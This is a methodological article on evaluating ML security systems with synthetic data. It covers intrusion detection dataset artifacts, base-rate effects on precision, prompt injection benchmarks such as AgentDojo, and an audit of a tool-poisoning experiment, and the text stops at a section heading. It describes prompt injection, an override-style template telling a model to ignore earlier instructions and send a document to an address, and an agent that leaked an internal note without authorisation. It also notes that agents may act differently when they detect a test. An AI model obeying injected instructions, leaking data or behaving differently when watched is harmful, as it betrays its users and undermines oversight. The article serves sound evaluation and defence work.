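# Reporting standards for evidence in machine learning security evaluations on synthetic data

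## What is a security evaluation on synthetic data?

A security evaluation measures how well a security technology works, for example what share of attacks a detector catches, how often an attack gets through, or how much a defence helps. It requires a set of hostile and harmless cases, each labelled as one or the other. The cases can come from real use, such as traffic that a company captured on its own network, or from a program, simulator or language model that made them to use in the evaluation. Cases made this way are called synthetic data, and whatever makes them is called the generator.

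Machine learning security evaluations, which test a trained model or technology that contains one, rely heavily on synthetic data. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2024) write in *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* that researchers commonly use synthetic data or mix several sources because there are few public collections of real attacks. Synthetic data is also common in language model benchmarks (standard test sets). Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 of these benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and found that 47.5% add synthetic examples to increase their size.

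### Detectors, attacks and defences

A paper in this field usually tests a detector, an attack or a defence. A detector sorts cases into hostile and harmless. Network intrusion detection systems do this for traffic, malware scanners for files, and vulnerability finders for code. An attack is a method of making a system do something its owner does not want, and the researcher measures how often it works. A defence is a change intended to make attacks on a system fail. It may contain a detector or restrict what the system can do.

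Much recent work concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read, such as an email or a web page. The attack can work because the model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, with no formal way to tell them apart. The danger is greater with AI agents, which are language models connected to tools such as an inbox or a bank account. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *AgentDojo*, a test environment for agents, to measure attacks and defences together. Their attacks achieved the attacker's goal in less than 25% of cases against the best-performing agents of that time, and adding an attack detector reduced this to 8%.

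Researchers also use language models as security tools. *Chasing Shadows*, by Evertz, Risse and colleagues, surveys 72 papers from leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 34 apply a language model to a security task such as finding or repairing vulnerabilities, and 38 study the security and safety of the models themselves.

### From data to claim

To get from the cases to the claim in the abstract, the researcher decides how to collect or make the data, what task to set, what counts as success, how to turn the outcomes into a score and what to claim from it. Bean and colleagues describe nearly the same chain for language model benchmarks, from a phenomenon to a task that stands for it, then a metric and a claim. In GSM8K, a well-known set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the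 problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. A high score supports a claim about reasoning only if every step in the chain is valid.

In security, the rule for success is called the endpoint. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (Ahmed and Abbas, 2026) defines it as a deterministic mapping from the recorded evidence of a run to an outcome class, so the same behaviour must always get the same outcome. In the paper's notation, Y* = h(B), where B is the record of what the system did (which tools it called, whether it had authority to call them, where the data went) and h is a fixed rule that assigns an outcome such as "benign task failure" or "hijack attempt".

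Two endpoints applied to the same runs can give very different numbers. In WASP, a benchmark for agents that browse the web, attacks diverted the agents in 17 to 86% of cases, but according to *AgentDrift* (2026) the agents completed the attacker's full goal in at most 16%. Either figure could be reported as the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that reach their stated goal, depending on which goal the researcher stated. In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) point out that the term can cover anything from generating prohibited text to changing an external system. They recommend that researchers distinguish between a changed response, a changed plan or action, and a verifiable effect on an external system.

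The threat model describes what the attacker knows, can change and wants. In Ahmed and Abbas's tests, the attacker could rewrite the descriptions that tell an agent what each tool is for, but could not change the user's request, the model's weights or the tools themselves. In *PIDS-Bench*, a benchmark for prompt injection detectors, Shire and Kim (2026) assume an attacker who uses six fixed types of attack and gets no feedback from the detector. A detector that does well against this attacker could still do badly against someone who tries a hundred wordings and keeps the one that passes.

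When the system under test learns from data, the researcher also has to divide the cases. The model learns from a training set, and the score comes from a test set it has not seen. Many studies also hold back a validation set for choosing settings such as the detection threshold. Shire and Kim split 35,000 prompts into 27,093 for training, 3,989 for validation and 3,918 for testing. A purely random split of synthetic data risks leakage, because one original prompt can have many near-copies, and some will land in the training set and others in the test set. Shire and Kim therefore grouped every paraphrase with its source and assigned each family to a single part.

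### Four kinds of synthetic data

Intrusion detection researchers often set up a test network of virtual machines, run scripts on it that imitate ordinary users and attackers, and record the traffic. *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets* (Flood, Engelen and colleagues) examines seven highly cited datasets of simulated traffic. One of them, CIC IDS 2017, comes from a network of just 14 machines and summarises each connection in 80 measurements. Another, UNSW-NB15, combines the output of a hardware traffic generator with harmless traffic from a cyber range (a practice network).

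Prompts for testing language models often start from templates. A template is a text with gaps that a program fills, for example an order to ignore earlier instructions and send [document] to [address]. A language model can also vary a prompt more loosely by paraphrasing it. In PIDS-Bench, GPT-4o-mini wrote three paraphrases of each real seed prompt for attacks that hide the instruction in an encoding such as Base64 and for attacks inside the parameters of a tool call. These paraphrases make up 801 of the 2,070 attacks in the test set. The harmless prompts are also paraphrases by GPT-4o-mini.

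Researchers plant bugs in real programs to test tools that look for vulnerabilities. *An Empirical Study on Benchmarks of Artificial Software Vulnerabilities* (2020) describes LAVA, a system that automatically adds memory corruption bugs, flaws that let an attacker tamper with a program's memory, to C and C++ code on demand. People can also plant bugs by hand. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ended its two-year AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025 with a final in which autonomous systems had to find and fix 63 vulnerabilities in open-source software. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, report that the organisers made most of these by hand, basing them on historical flaws. The historical flaws themselves might have been in the training data of the systems' language models.

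AgentDojo gives agents 74 mock tools for simulated email, calendars, cloud storage, Slack, banking and travel booking. The researchers wrote the dummy data behind these tools by hand, or had language models draft it and then inspected it. An agent gets one of 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, but the data it reads contains an instruction to do something else. Pairing the tasks with attacker goals gives 629 security cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that the malicious text sits at marked points inside realistic content, such as an email body, and that after the run a fixed function inspects the simulated environment to check, for example, whether the money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues preferred such functions to a language model as judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

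### Why researchers make their own data

The main attraction is the labels. Whoever plants a bug knows where it is. For a LAVA bug there is even proof, because each one comes with an input that triggers it, and *Automated Customized Bug-Benchmark Generation* (2019) adds that a check on the program's exit code confirms the effect. Known labels give a known denominator. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) puts the finalists' haul at 54 of the 63 synthetic vulnerabilities, or 86%. The same systems found 18 real vulnerabilities that nobody had planted, and no such percentage exists for those, since nobody knows how many there were to find. (Even planted bugs need careful counting. DARPA first gave the total as 70, which would have made the rate 77%.)

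Labels on real data are much less reliable. Arp and colleagues note that reliable labels are typically missing for network attacks and malware, so researchers rely on outside services that do not always agree with one another. But the accuracy of a synthetic label depends on the generator. A paraphrase in PIDS-Bench inherits the label of the original, which is correct as long as the rewriting kept the attack intact. Evertz and colleagues warn that when a language model assigns the labels, its output can look correct and still contain subtle errors.

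Researchers also use synthetic data to protect privacy. Real network traffic contains people's communications, and Flood and colleagues see severe privacy drawbacks in releasing it. Synthetic data can also help when real examples are rare. Shire and Kim used paraphrases for the two attack types with the fewest labelled examples.

Synthetic data also gives researchers more control over the experiment. Ahmed and Abbas compared an agent's behaviour under clean and poisoned tool descriptions while keeping the user's task, the system prompt and the model settings fixed. Their mock tools returned canned weather reports, inventory lists or an internal note, and the agent had nowhere to send anything except a local mock outbox. An experiment like that would be hard to arrange on a live company's systems, and harder to justify.

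### Hits, misses and false alarms

To illustrate the standard measures, suppose a team builds a prompt injection detector and tests it on 1,000 prompts. Of these, 400 are attacks that a program generated from 20 templates, with 20 attacks per template. The other 600 are harmless. The detector flags 380 of the attacks and 3 of the harmless prompts.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
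| Attack prompts | 380 | 20 | 400 |
| Harmless prompts | 3 | 597 | 600 |

The true positive rate, also known as recall, is the share of attacks that the detector flags: 380 of 400, or 95%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags: 3 of 600, or 0.5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are attacks: 380 of 383, or 99.2%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R), which is 0.97 here. If an attack counts as successful when it gets past the detector, as in PIDS-Bench, the attack success rate is 20 of 400, or 5%. This test does not measure whether the model behind the detector would have obeyed those 20 prompts.

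All of these figures apply to one operating point. Most detectors score each case and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless prompts.

### The base rate

In the test above, the team chose to make 40% of the prompts attacks. This share is called the base rate. Similar mixes are normal in test sets. For example, one test set in *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a re-evaluation of prompt injection detectors, contains 432 injected and 585 harmless tool outputs. When a deployed detector screens every tool output, a far larger share of the outputs is harmless.

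Precision is very sensitive to this. Write π for the base rate, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate. A share π × TPR of all cases are attacks that the detector flags, and a share (1 − π) × FPR are harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the first as a fraction of both together, a formula that *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, also uses:

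precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is an attack. A million prompts then contain 1,000 attacks and 999,000 harmless prompts. The invented detector that scored 99.2% catches 950 of the attacks and flags 4,995 of the harmless prompts. Its precision is therefore 950 / (950 + 4,995), or about 16%, which means that roughly five in six of its alarms are false.

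| Base rate | Attacks caught per million prompts | False alarms per million | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (the test set) | 380,000 | 3,000 | 99.2% |
| 10% | 95,000 | 4,500 | 95.5% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 4,950 | 65.7% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 4,995 | 16.0% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |

Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false alarm rate, rather than the ability to recognise intrusions, limits what an intrusion detection system can do. In the example, catching every attack would raise the detector's precision at one attack per 1,000 only from 16.0% to 16.7%. Cutting its false alarms by 90% instead would raise precision to about 66%.

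Precision falls in the same way for real detectors. The strongest one that Shire and Kim trained has an F1 above 0.98 on their test set, but its precision is 0.893 when there are nine harmless prompts for each attack and 0.070 when there are 999. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar case for the AUROC, a popular summary measure. The AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless case, and like the true and false positive rates, it does not depend on the base rate. One detector with a respectable AUROC of 0.879 has a precision of 0.076 when 2% of cases are attacks, which is about twelve false alerts for each true one, and 0.004 when 0.1% are.

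A detector with a precision of 16% can still be useful. Five false alarms for each attack detected may be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a quick second check, but probably not if it blocks a customer's request. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) makes this point about calls to confirm a transfer, which are easier to justify when the sum is large. It also recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates, because hardly anyone knows the true base rate.

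The formula corrects only for the base rate. Its result is accurate only if the 95% and the 0.5% measured in the test also hold in real use. The false positive rate in particular depends on which harmless cases the researcher picked. For the detector with the AUROC of 0.879, precision at a 2% base rate is 0.117 if all the harmless cases are ordinary and 0.039 if they are all hard negatives, which are harmless cases that resemble attacks.

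Whether to believe such numbers depends on their validity, which methodologists divide into several kinds. Internal validity means that the result has the cause the researcher gives for it, for example that the detector caught the 380 prompts because they carry injected instructions, not because of an artifact the templates left in the text. Construct validity, in Bean and colleagues' account, is how far a score is evidence about the thing it is supposed to measure, here the ability to recognise prompt injection. External validity is how far the result holds elsewhere, for instance against attackers who have never seen the 20 templates.

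## Why can a high score on synthetic data mislead?

A detector that learns from examples uses any differences that separate the hostile cases from the harmless ones. In synthetic data, some of these differences may come from the generator. The attacks might run on one machine and the ordinary traffic on another, or the templates for hostile prompts might all end in a web address. Such differences are artifacts, because they correlate with the label but have nothing to do with the attack. A detector that relies on them scores well as long as its training and test cases come from the same generator, but may fail in real use, where the artifacts are missing.

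A high score can also mislead when the synthetic data leaves out harmless but unusual traffic. Real networks carry traffic from broken software, misspelt requests and visitors who connect only once. If a simulated network has none of this, almost anything unusual in it is an attack, so a detector that flags whatever is unusual will raise few false alarms. The most comprehensive intrusion detection tests of the 1990s had both problems.

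### The DARPA evaluations

MIT's Lincoln Laboratory evaluated intrusion detection systems for DARPA in 1998 and 1999. *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, 2000) describes the second evaluation. The team built the network of a fictional Air Force base, where programs simulated hundreds of secretaries, programmers and managers. The simulated staff browsed the web, sent mail and logged in to remote computers about as often as the staff of one real base. The team then launched more than 200 attacks of 58 types against four computers and a router. Because the traffic was synthetic, they could attack the machines without disrupting a working base and share the recordings without exposing anyone's mail.

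Eight research groups entered 18 systems. They had three weeks of training data for tuning, then received two weeks of unlabeled test data and returned a list of alarms. An alarm counted as a detection if it gave the right victim and the right time to within 60 seconds. The evaluators compared the systems at no more than ten false alarms a day, and nearly all reached their best detection rate within that limit.

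Lippmann and colleagues suspected that the false alarm rates were low because the traffic was light, its composition hardly changed, and the groups had three weeks to tune their systems. They warned that the rates might not hold at any operational site.

McHugh argues in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, which mostly addresses the 1998 round, that the published record gave no reason to expect a system to raise false alarms on the artificial traffic as it would on real traffic. The evaluators had compared the two on features such as word frequencies in email and the use of Unix commands. Lippmann and colleagues report, however, that they designed the text in mail, logins and file transfers so that ASIM, a system the Air Force already used, would raise about as many false alarms as it did in operation. This makes the false alarm results more credible for systems that search for keywords,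 as ASIM does, but not for detectors that use addresses or other packet header data.

McHugh also pointed to the missing internet "crud", the odd but legitimate packets that faulty software constantly sends, some of which look just like attacks. The traffic volume also seemed too low. Four of the training days averaged between 9 and 51 kilobits per second for a base with supposedly hundreds of workstations, while a single building at Portland State University with about 100 workstations averaged around 500. Probes are by far the most common hostile activity in practice, but they made up only 64 of the roughly 300 attacks in the 1998 data.

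McHugh left open whether any of this affected the results ("Perhaps and perhaps not"). Researchers often have good reasons to work in contrived settings, but in McHugh's view they must then show that the setting did not affect the outcome, for example with a pilot study. McHugh found no sign that the laboratory had run one.

### A detector that reads one byte

Mahoney and Chan (2003) tested this question directly in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data for Network Anomaly Detection*. They built a detector that they said "could not possibly work". It reads a single byte from each packet that requests a connection to the protected network. During training, it records which of the 256 possible values occur. During the test, it raises an alarm when it finds a value that never occurred in training, unless it has found another such value in the past minute.

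Mahoney and Chan used the first two weeks of the 1999 data to find promising bytes, then trained the detector on the third week and tested it on the last two, which contain traces of 177 attacks. The best version reads the third byte of the source address (the 2 in 192.0.2.7). It detected 79 of the 177 attacks, or 45%, with 43 false alarms. The top four systems in the official evaluation had detected between 40% and 55% of the attacks they were supposed to find, and were allowed 100 false alarms.

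Next they mixed in an equal duration of traffic from a university department's server, shifting the timestamps so that the server seemed to belong to the simulated base. They left the attacks unchanged, but the same detector, trained and tested on the mixture, found none of them.

| Byte examined | Simulated traffic: attacks detected / false alarms | Mixed with real traffic: attacks detected / false alarms |
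|---|---|---|
| Source address, first byte | 64 / 41 | 4 / 0 |
| Source address, third byte | 79 / 43 | 0 / 0 |
| Source address, fourth byte | 71 / 16 | 0 / 0 |
| Time to live (TTL) | 24 / 4 | 5 / 43 |
| TCP window size, high byte | 15 / 2 | 7 / 112 |
| Destination port, high byte | 4 / 0 | 4 / 1,664 |

On the mixture, the third-byte detector raised no alarms because the training traffic already contained every value that appeared later. The first-byte detector still caught four attacks, all instances of neptune. Neptune forges source addresses from an unassigned part of the address space, so an unusual address is a real sign of this attack.

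To find out why the detector had done so well, Mahoney and Chan compared the simulated traffic with the real traffic.

| Incoming traffic | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct source addresses | 29 | 24,924 |
| Distinct TCP window sizes | 7 | 523 |
| Distinct TTL values | 9 | 177 |
| Distinct browsers and other web clients | 5 | 807 |
| Distinct versions of SSH clients | 1 | 32 |

The real sample was larger, with about four times as many connection requests, but size does not explain the gap. Half of the 29 simulated addresses appear within the first 0.1% of the traffic, and hardly any new ones appear after that. In the real traffic, 53% of the addresses appear only in the second half. New addresses connect to a real public server all day, but on the simulated base a new address was suspicious in itself. The detector therefore flagged attacks on public web and mail servers only because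 the attacker's address was new.

The attacks also contained artifacts. In many hostile packets, the TTL, a counter that stops packets from circulating forever, was one lower than in ordinary traffic. Mahoney and Chan believe this happened because the laboratory generated the attacks and the background traffic on different physical machines. The simulated smurf attack was recognisable by checksum errors that the real attack would not produce.

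They then retested five proper detectors, four of which they had developed. For each detection, they checked whether the feature that set off the alarm had a plausible connection with the attack. For example, an odd source address counted as legitimate evidence of an attack that forges addresses, but not of an attack on a public web server. The table gives the results for those four detectors at 100 false alarms.

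| Detector | Detected in simulated traffic | Of these, legitimate | Detected in mixed traffic | Of these, legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHAD | 51 | 31 | 23 | 19 |
| ALAD | 47 | 16 | 12 | 10 |
| LERAD | 87 | 49 | 30 | 25 |
| NETAD | 128 | 61 | 41 | 27 |

Most of the suspect detections disappeared, as expected if they came from artifacts. But the detectors also lost many legitimate detections, more than half in NETAD's case. Real traffic is more varied, so it hides some attacks and causes false alarms that use up the number allowed.

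The study has weaknesses. All the real traffic was collected at one university, about three years after the simulation. It also contained some attacks of its own, including 33 suspicious web requests, which might have taught the detectors to treat similar attacks as normal. Mahoney and Chan admit that their rules for legitimate detections are somewhat subjective. These weaknesses seem unlikely to explain a drop from 79 detections to none. Their criticism applies mainly to anomaly detectors, which learn what is normal and flag departures from it. A system that searches for the signatures of known attacks depends much less on the background traffic.

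### Newer datasets

KDD99, which derives from the DARPA recordings, was the standard benchmark for intrusion detection for many years. Researchers have since built replacements, and published detectors score close to 100% on them. Layeghy, Gallagher and Portmann (2021), in *Benchmarking the Benchmark*, examined whether the harmless traffic in three of these replacements, UNSW-NB15, CIC IDS 2017 and TON-IoT, resembles real traffic. They compared it with a day of traffic from an Australian internet provider and a day from the University of Queensland, after removing anything that looked like an attack.

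They compared nine features of the traffic, such as the duration of a flow (the record of one connection), the size of packets and the number of sources that contact each address. To measure how far apart two datasets are on a feature, they used the Wasserstein distance:

W(u, v) = ∫ |U − V|

Here U and V are the cumulative distributions of the feature in the two datasets, and W is the area between their curves, which is zero if the distributions are identical. The two real networks are close to each other when W is averaged over all nine features, although one serves businesses and the other a university faculty. The synthetic datasets are much further from both, with CIC IDS 2017 the closest. However, two networks are a small sample of the world's traffic, and a difference in distributions does not show how much a detector's score would fall, a question Layeghy and colleagues leave open.

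Even if the harmless traffic were perfectly realistic, a high score could still mislead, because the synthetic attacks can be too alike. Flood and colleagues found that every denial-of-service attack (an attempt to overwhelm a server) in CIC IDS 2017 targets the same web page. As a result, 97% of the recorded server response sizes for these attacks are within 1% of 11,595 bytes, and no harmless flow has that value. A detector can therefore identify the attacks by the size of the page. LUCID, a neural network that takes 100 inputs for each flow, has an F1 of 0.997 on this data, and so does a much simpler model that Flood and colleagues gave only three inputs.

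The TTL is also a problem in UNSW-NB15 (2015), where the TTL and the network protocol together separate hostile from harmless traffic with 98% accuracy. The TTL seems to reveal a machine's operating system, and the machines under attack ran a different mix of operating systems from those that received ordinary traffic.

Flood and colleagues also trained classifiers on one feature at a time. In CIC IDS 2018, the initial TCP window size identifies an attack called Hulk almost perfectly. CIC IDS 2017, from the same institute, contains the same attack and feature, but there the classifier does not recognise a single Hulk flow. If the window size were a property of the attack, it should have identified Hulk in both datasets.

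The labels in synthetic data can also be wrong, even though its makers should know what it contains. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, found that the makers of CIC IDS 2017 had labelled flows by address and time alone, without checking whether they contained an attack. Many flows labelled as web attacks are connections over which the attacker sent no data. A wrong setting made the Hulk attack tool request that the server close connections instead of keeping them open, which made the attack ineffective. The software that divided the traffic into flows also treated connections as finished too early, and the leftover pieces make up 25.9% of the dataset.

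Such errors can lower a score as well as raise it. After Engelen and colleagues corrected what they could, their classifiers did better than any previously reported on this data. Flood and colleagues saw a similar effect with CADE, a system for detecting new kinds of attack. CADE had used the timestamp, which is a strong clue in CIC IDS 2018 because each attack occupies a narrow period. When Flood and colleagues removed the timestamp, CADE's F1 on one attack type fell from 0.9999 to 0.0537. With corrected labels and still no timestamp, its F1 was 0.9964 on that attack type but zero on another.

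A detector can score high on some datasets by making a single comparison, such as whether a packet count is above or below a fixed value. In *Castles Built on Sand*, D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues tested such classifiers on 17 datasets of network traffic and malware, after removing known giveaways from several of them. On USB-IDS-1, a collection of denial-of-service attacks, one comparison gives an AUROC of 0.999. On CIC-MalMem2022, which contains measurements of computer memory with and without malware, each of the five best features alone gives at least 0.987.

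A result like this means that the dataset cannot show whether a complicated detector is better than a crude one. A high score on it is about as likely to come from a detector that relies on an artifact as from one that recognises attacks. A naive detector is therefore a useful routine check, but a result like this does not prove that there is an artifact. A flood of traffic, for example, may well be recognisable from one number.

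The one-comparison classifiers did no better than chance on CTU-13 and CIDDS-001, because the few remaining features take the same values in hostile and harmless traffic. They also did worse when datasets were combined. For distributed denial-of-service attacks, which come from many machines at once, averaging the classifiers gives an AUROC of 0.999 on a corrected version of CIC IDS 2017 but 0.84 on attacks pooled from three datasets. D'hooge and colleagues attribute the drop to the pooled data being more varied and having more giveaways removed.

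### Artifacts from mixed sources

Even real cases can create artifacts when they are combined from different sources, as Arp, Quiring and colleagues showed with Android malware in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*. They used AndroZoo, a collection of more than 11 million apps from 18 sources. Roughly 80% of its apps come from Google Play, the official store, but about 70% of those flagged by at least ten antivirus programs come from Chinese app markets. A researcher who samples harmless and malicious apps at random from this collection will therefore get most of the harmless ones from Google Play and most of the malware from Chinese markets.

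To measure the effect, Arp and colleagues built two datasets with the same 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play. They added 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese markets to one dataset and 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play to the other. They then trained and tested two established detection methods on each dataset.

| | Malware from Chinese markets | Malware from Google Play |
|---|---|---|
| DREBIN, recall | 96.4% | 84.6% |
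| DREBIN, accuracy | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| OPSEQS, recall | 88.3% | 73.4% |
| OPSEQS, accuracy | 97.2% | 94.8% |

Accuracy hardly changes because ten in eleven apps are harmless, but both methods miss far more malware when they can no longer identify it by its source. One of the five features that most strongly marked an app as harmless was the address play.google.com, which indicates where an app comes from, not what it does. The artifact may not explain the whole drop, since malware that gets into Google Play may be better disguised than malware elsewhere. But that would not explain why the store's web address so strongly marks an app as harmless.

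The same study found possible artifacts in a dataset of 39,757 code snippets used to train vulnerability detectors. About 74% of the snippets have no vulnerability, but buffers of certain sizes occur almost only in these snippets. For example, 115 of the 116 buffers of size 32 are in snippets without a vulnerability. Arp and colleagues concluded that VulDeePecker, a neural network trained on this data, relies on combinations of such artifacts. The evidence is indirect because the network's input contains placeholders instead of the actual numbers. Arp and colleagues also showed that a simple linear classifier with one-eighteenth as many parameters detects 96.3% of the vulnerabilities, compared with 81.8% for VulDeePecker at the same false positive rate. This suggests that the network gains little from processing the code in order.

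An AI agent may notice that its setting is artificial, and may then behave differently with a mock inbox than with a real one. Researchers can look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning, but the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in pre-deployment tests, several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor appear to be weakening.

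### What attack and defence results can show

Mahoney and Chan could expose the flaws in the DARPA data only because they had labelled synthetic attacks that they could combine with different background traffic. They recommended keeping the simulated attacks, most of which they considered accurate, and adding real traffic. Flood and colleagues also used a generator to improve a dataset, producing denial-of-service attacks with 60 combinations of network speed and page size. This lets a researcher train a detector under some conditions and test it under others.

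A synthetic test can show that a system has a weakness more easily than it can show that a defence works. One successful attack is enough to show a weakness. If a malicious email makes an agent in AgentDojo transfer money, then that agent, with those tools, is vulnerable to that email, even though the bank is a mock-up. A claim that a defence works is much broader, because it covers every attack that the threat model allows, including those that nobody has tried. The test contains only a sample of these attacks, and the generator determines which.

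The 1999 evaluation fits this pattern. Lippmann and colleagues doubted that their false alarm rates would hold elsewhere, but they considered the missed attacks relatively independent of the details of the test. All 18 systems completely missed ten of the 58 attack types. The best systems in each category detected 72% of the old, non-stealthy attacks, but only 19% of the new ones. The evaluators could often explain the misses. For example, many systems missed an attack on ARP, the protocol that matches network addresses to machines, because they did not monitor ARP, so they would miss the attack on a real network too.

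However, a successful attack is limited evidence. AJSMA disguises hostile traffic by altering the features that a detector uses. On UNSW-NB15, it deceived neural networks every time when it had access to their internals, and 79% of the time when the disguise was made for a different network. It deceived decision trees, a simpler kind of model, in 16.6% of cases. Flood and colleagues then tried a trivial attack, changing the protocol of all hostile flows to UDP and giving them the TTL values of harmless traffic. This deceived every model every time, without access to their internals.

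Both attacks reveal a real weakness in the models tested, which rely on artifacts in UNSW-NB15. But a detector trained on other data may not have that weakness, and AJSMA's success rate is weak evidence of the method's quality when a trivial change does better. Both attacks also alter a table of measurements, on the assumption that a TCP attack still works when converted to UDP. The strength of an attack result therefore depends on what outcome was counted as success. The broken Hulk tool in CIC IDS 2017 shows that traffic can be labeled "attack" even when it cannot achieve the attack's purpose.

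A defence's failure in a synthetic test is usually informative because it means an attack succeeded. But the data can also cause the failure. The chance-level results on CTU-13 show only that the remaining features do not separate the two classes, so botnets may still be detectable.

A defence's success means most when the same attacks work without the defence. For example, fewer attacks succeeded when AgentDojo's agents got a detector, which is good evidence that the detector stops many of those attacks. But an attacker who knows about the detector can write new attacks to evade it.

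## What must be stated beside a headline score?

Published scores for intrusion detectors contradict one another. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, cites one comparison in which random forests, a method based on decision trees, reach 99.9% accuracy and two kinds of neural network reach 98%. Two other comparisons each rank a different kind of neural network first. Le argues that the best explanation is differences in test design, which can change a score by more than the gaps between methods. Le infers this from published results rather than an experiment, but it suggests that a score means little without the details of the test.

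| Detail to state | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Endpoint rule | To know which behaviour counted as success |
| Unit of analysis | To know how many independent observations there were |
| Model version and settings | To know which system the score describes |
| Operating point | To know how many false alarms came with the hits |
| Attempts per case | To tell an attack that works reliably from one that works occasionally |
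| Threat model | To know which attackers the result covers |
| Trivial baseline | To see how much the new method adds |
| Generator | To look for artifacts and see how varied the cases are |

### An audit of 10,200 runs

Ahmed and Abbas audited their own earlier experiment, which tested whether poisoned tool descriptions make AI agents misuse their tools. The result had seemed clear. Across 10,200 recorded runs, the grader, a program that assigned the outcomes, had marked attacks as successful only when the descriptions were poisoned.

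The number of runs Ahmed and Abbas reported was misleading because all but 180 were repeats. They used 15 distinct stimuli, each consisting of a user's task and the tool calls it should lead to. Each stimulus came with three versions of the tool information: a clean one, one with malicious instructions in the tool descriptions, and one with malicious instructions in a summary of what the tools can do. That makes 45 requests, or 180 across four models. Random sampling was turned off, so a model always gave the same answer to the same request. Running a request between 11 and 162 times showed that the software was consistent, but provided no further evidence about attacks.

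The right unit of analysis depends on the claim. The experiment has 180 observations of what these four models did, but a claim about agents' tasks in general rests on only 15 stimuli, so its confidence interval has to reflect the smaller number.

*Beyond Policy Engines* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a security company's paper on when software may carry out an action, reports 452 rows of results for one experiment. Of these, 360 are timings, and the paper warns that the rows are not 452 independent tests.

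The grader in Ahmed and Abbas's experiment was a bigger problem than the number of runs. Before it assigned an outcome, the software computed a flag:

A = 1{not utility} · 1{surface ≠ CLEAN}

The grader gave a run a harmless label if the tool information was clean or the run was meant to measure ordinary usefulness. Any other run in which the agent used at least two tools counted as a successful attack, or as something more serious if protected data had leaked. The grader did not check whether the user's task allowed those tool calls. An agent that made exactly the two calls its task required therefore counted as hijacked when the tool information was poisoned and as well behaved when it was clean.

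Ahmed and Abbas then wrote a new endpoint that uses only the record of what the agent did and what its task authorised. They finalised it before comparing the conditions, and regraded all 180 requests.

| Outcome under the new endpoint | Requests |
|---|---|
| Authorised task completed | 89 |
| Task failed, no unauthorised action | 3 |
| Hijack attempt | 1 |
| Verified transfer of protected data | 3 |
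| Invalid run | 84 |

The old grader had labelled 70 requests as successful attacks or hijack attempts, but 58 of them were authorised behaviour. In the three verified transfers, an agent running Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct read an internal note and then sent it to an outbox without authorisation. The text in the outbox matches the note exactly. All three transfers happened with poisoned tool information, and the same model kept to its authorised task when the information was clean. The transfers are good evidence that the model can leak data in this way, but they come from only two scenarios, too few to estimate how often it happens.

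A reader also needs to know what happened to the 84 invalid runs, in which the agent's output did not meet the requirements of the test software. The three transfers are 1.7% of all runs, but 3.1% of the valid ones. All 45 runs with Mistral-7B-Instruct were invalid. Reporting no successful attacks on this model would make it look secure, although the test had not measured its security.

### The treatment-invariance test

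Ahmed and Abbas propose a simple check for this kind of grading error. Let B be the record of the agent's behaviour, T the experimental condition (the treatment) and f the endpoint. For any two conditions T0 and T1, the endpoint must satisfy

f(B, T0) = f(B, T1)

To apply the test, a researcher takes a recorded run, changes only the condition label and grades the run again. If the outcome changes, the endpoint does not measure behaviour. In the original experiment, switching off the flag changed 31 of the attack success labels. Ordinary software tests had missed the problem because they checked only whether the grader followed its rules. One of them counted a poisoned description plus two tool calls as a successful attack.

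A valid endpoint must pass the test, because an outcome that changes while the behaviour stays the same cannot measure that behaviour. But an endpoint can pass by ignoring the condition and still be wrong. A grader that labels every run harmless would pass, and so would one that counts any two tool calls as an attack. The test can also miss an indirect dependence on the condition. If another program has already copied the condition into a field that is supposed to describe behaviour, holding B fixed also holds the copy fixed. Ahmed and Abbas's automated checker misses a planted error of this kind.

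Some questions about an endpoint require human judgement. Two reviewers, who did not know the conditions, graded the 96 valid requests. They agreed on all 96 but differed from the new endpoint on four. In one of these, the agent sent a weather report to an unauthorised recipient. The reviewers considered this a successful attack, while the endpoint classified it as only a hijack attempt because no protected data had leaked. Either answer is defensible, so a paper has to state which rule it uses.

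Outcome names can also mislead. In a second experiment by Wang and colleagues, 111 records are marked PASS, but the system approved the action in only six. PASS meant that the system did what the researchers expected, which was often to refuse.

### Model version and settings

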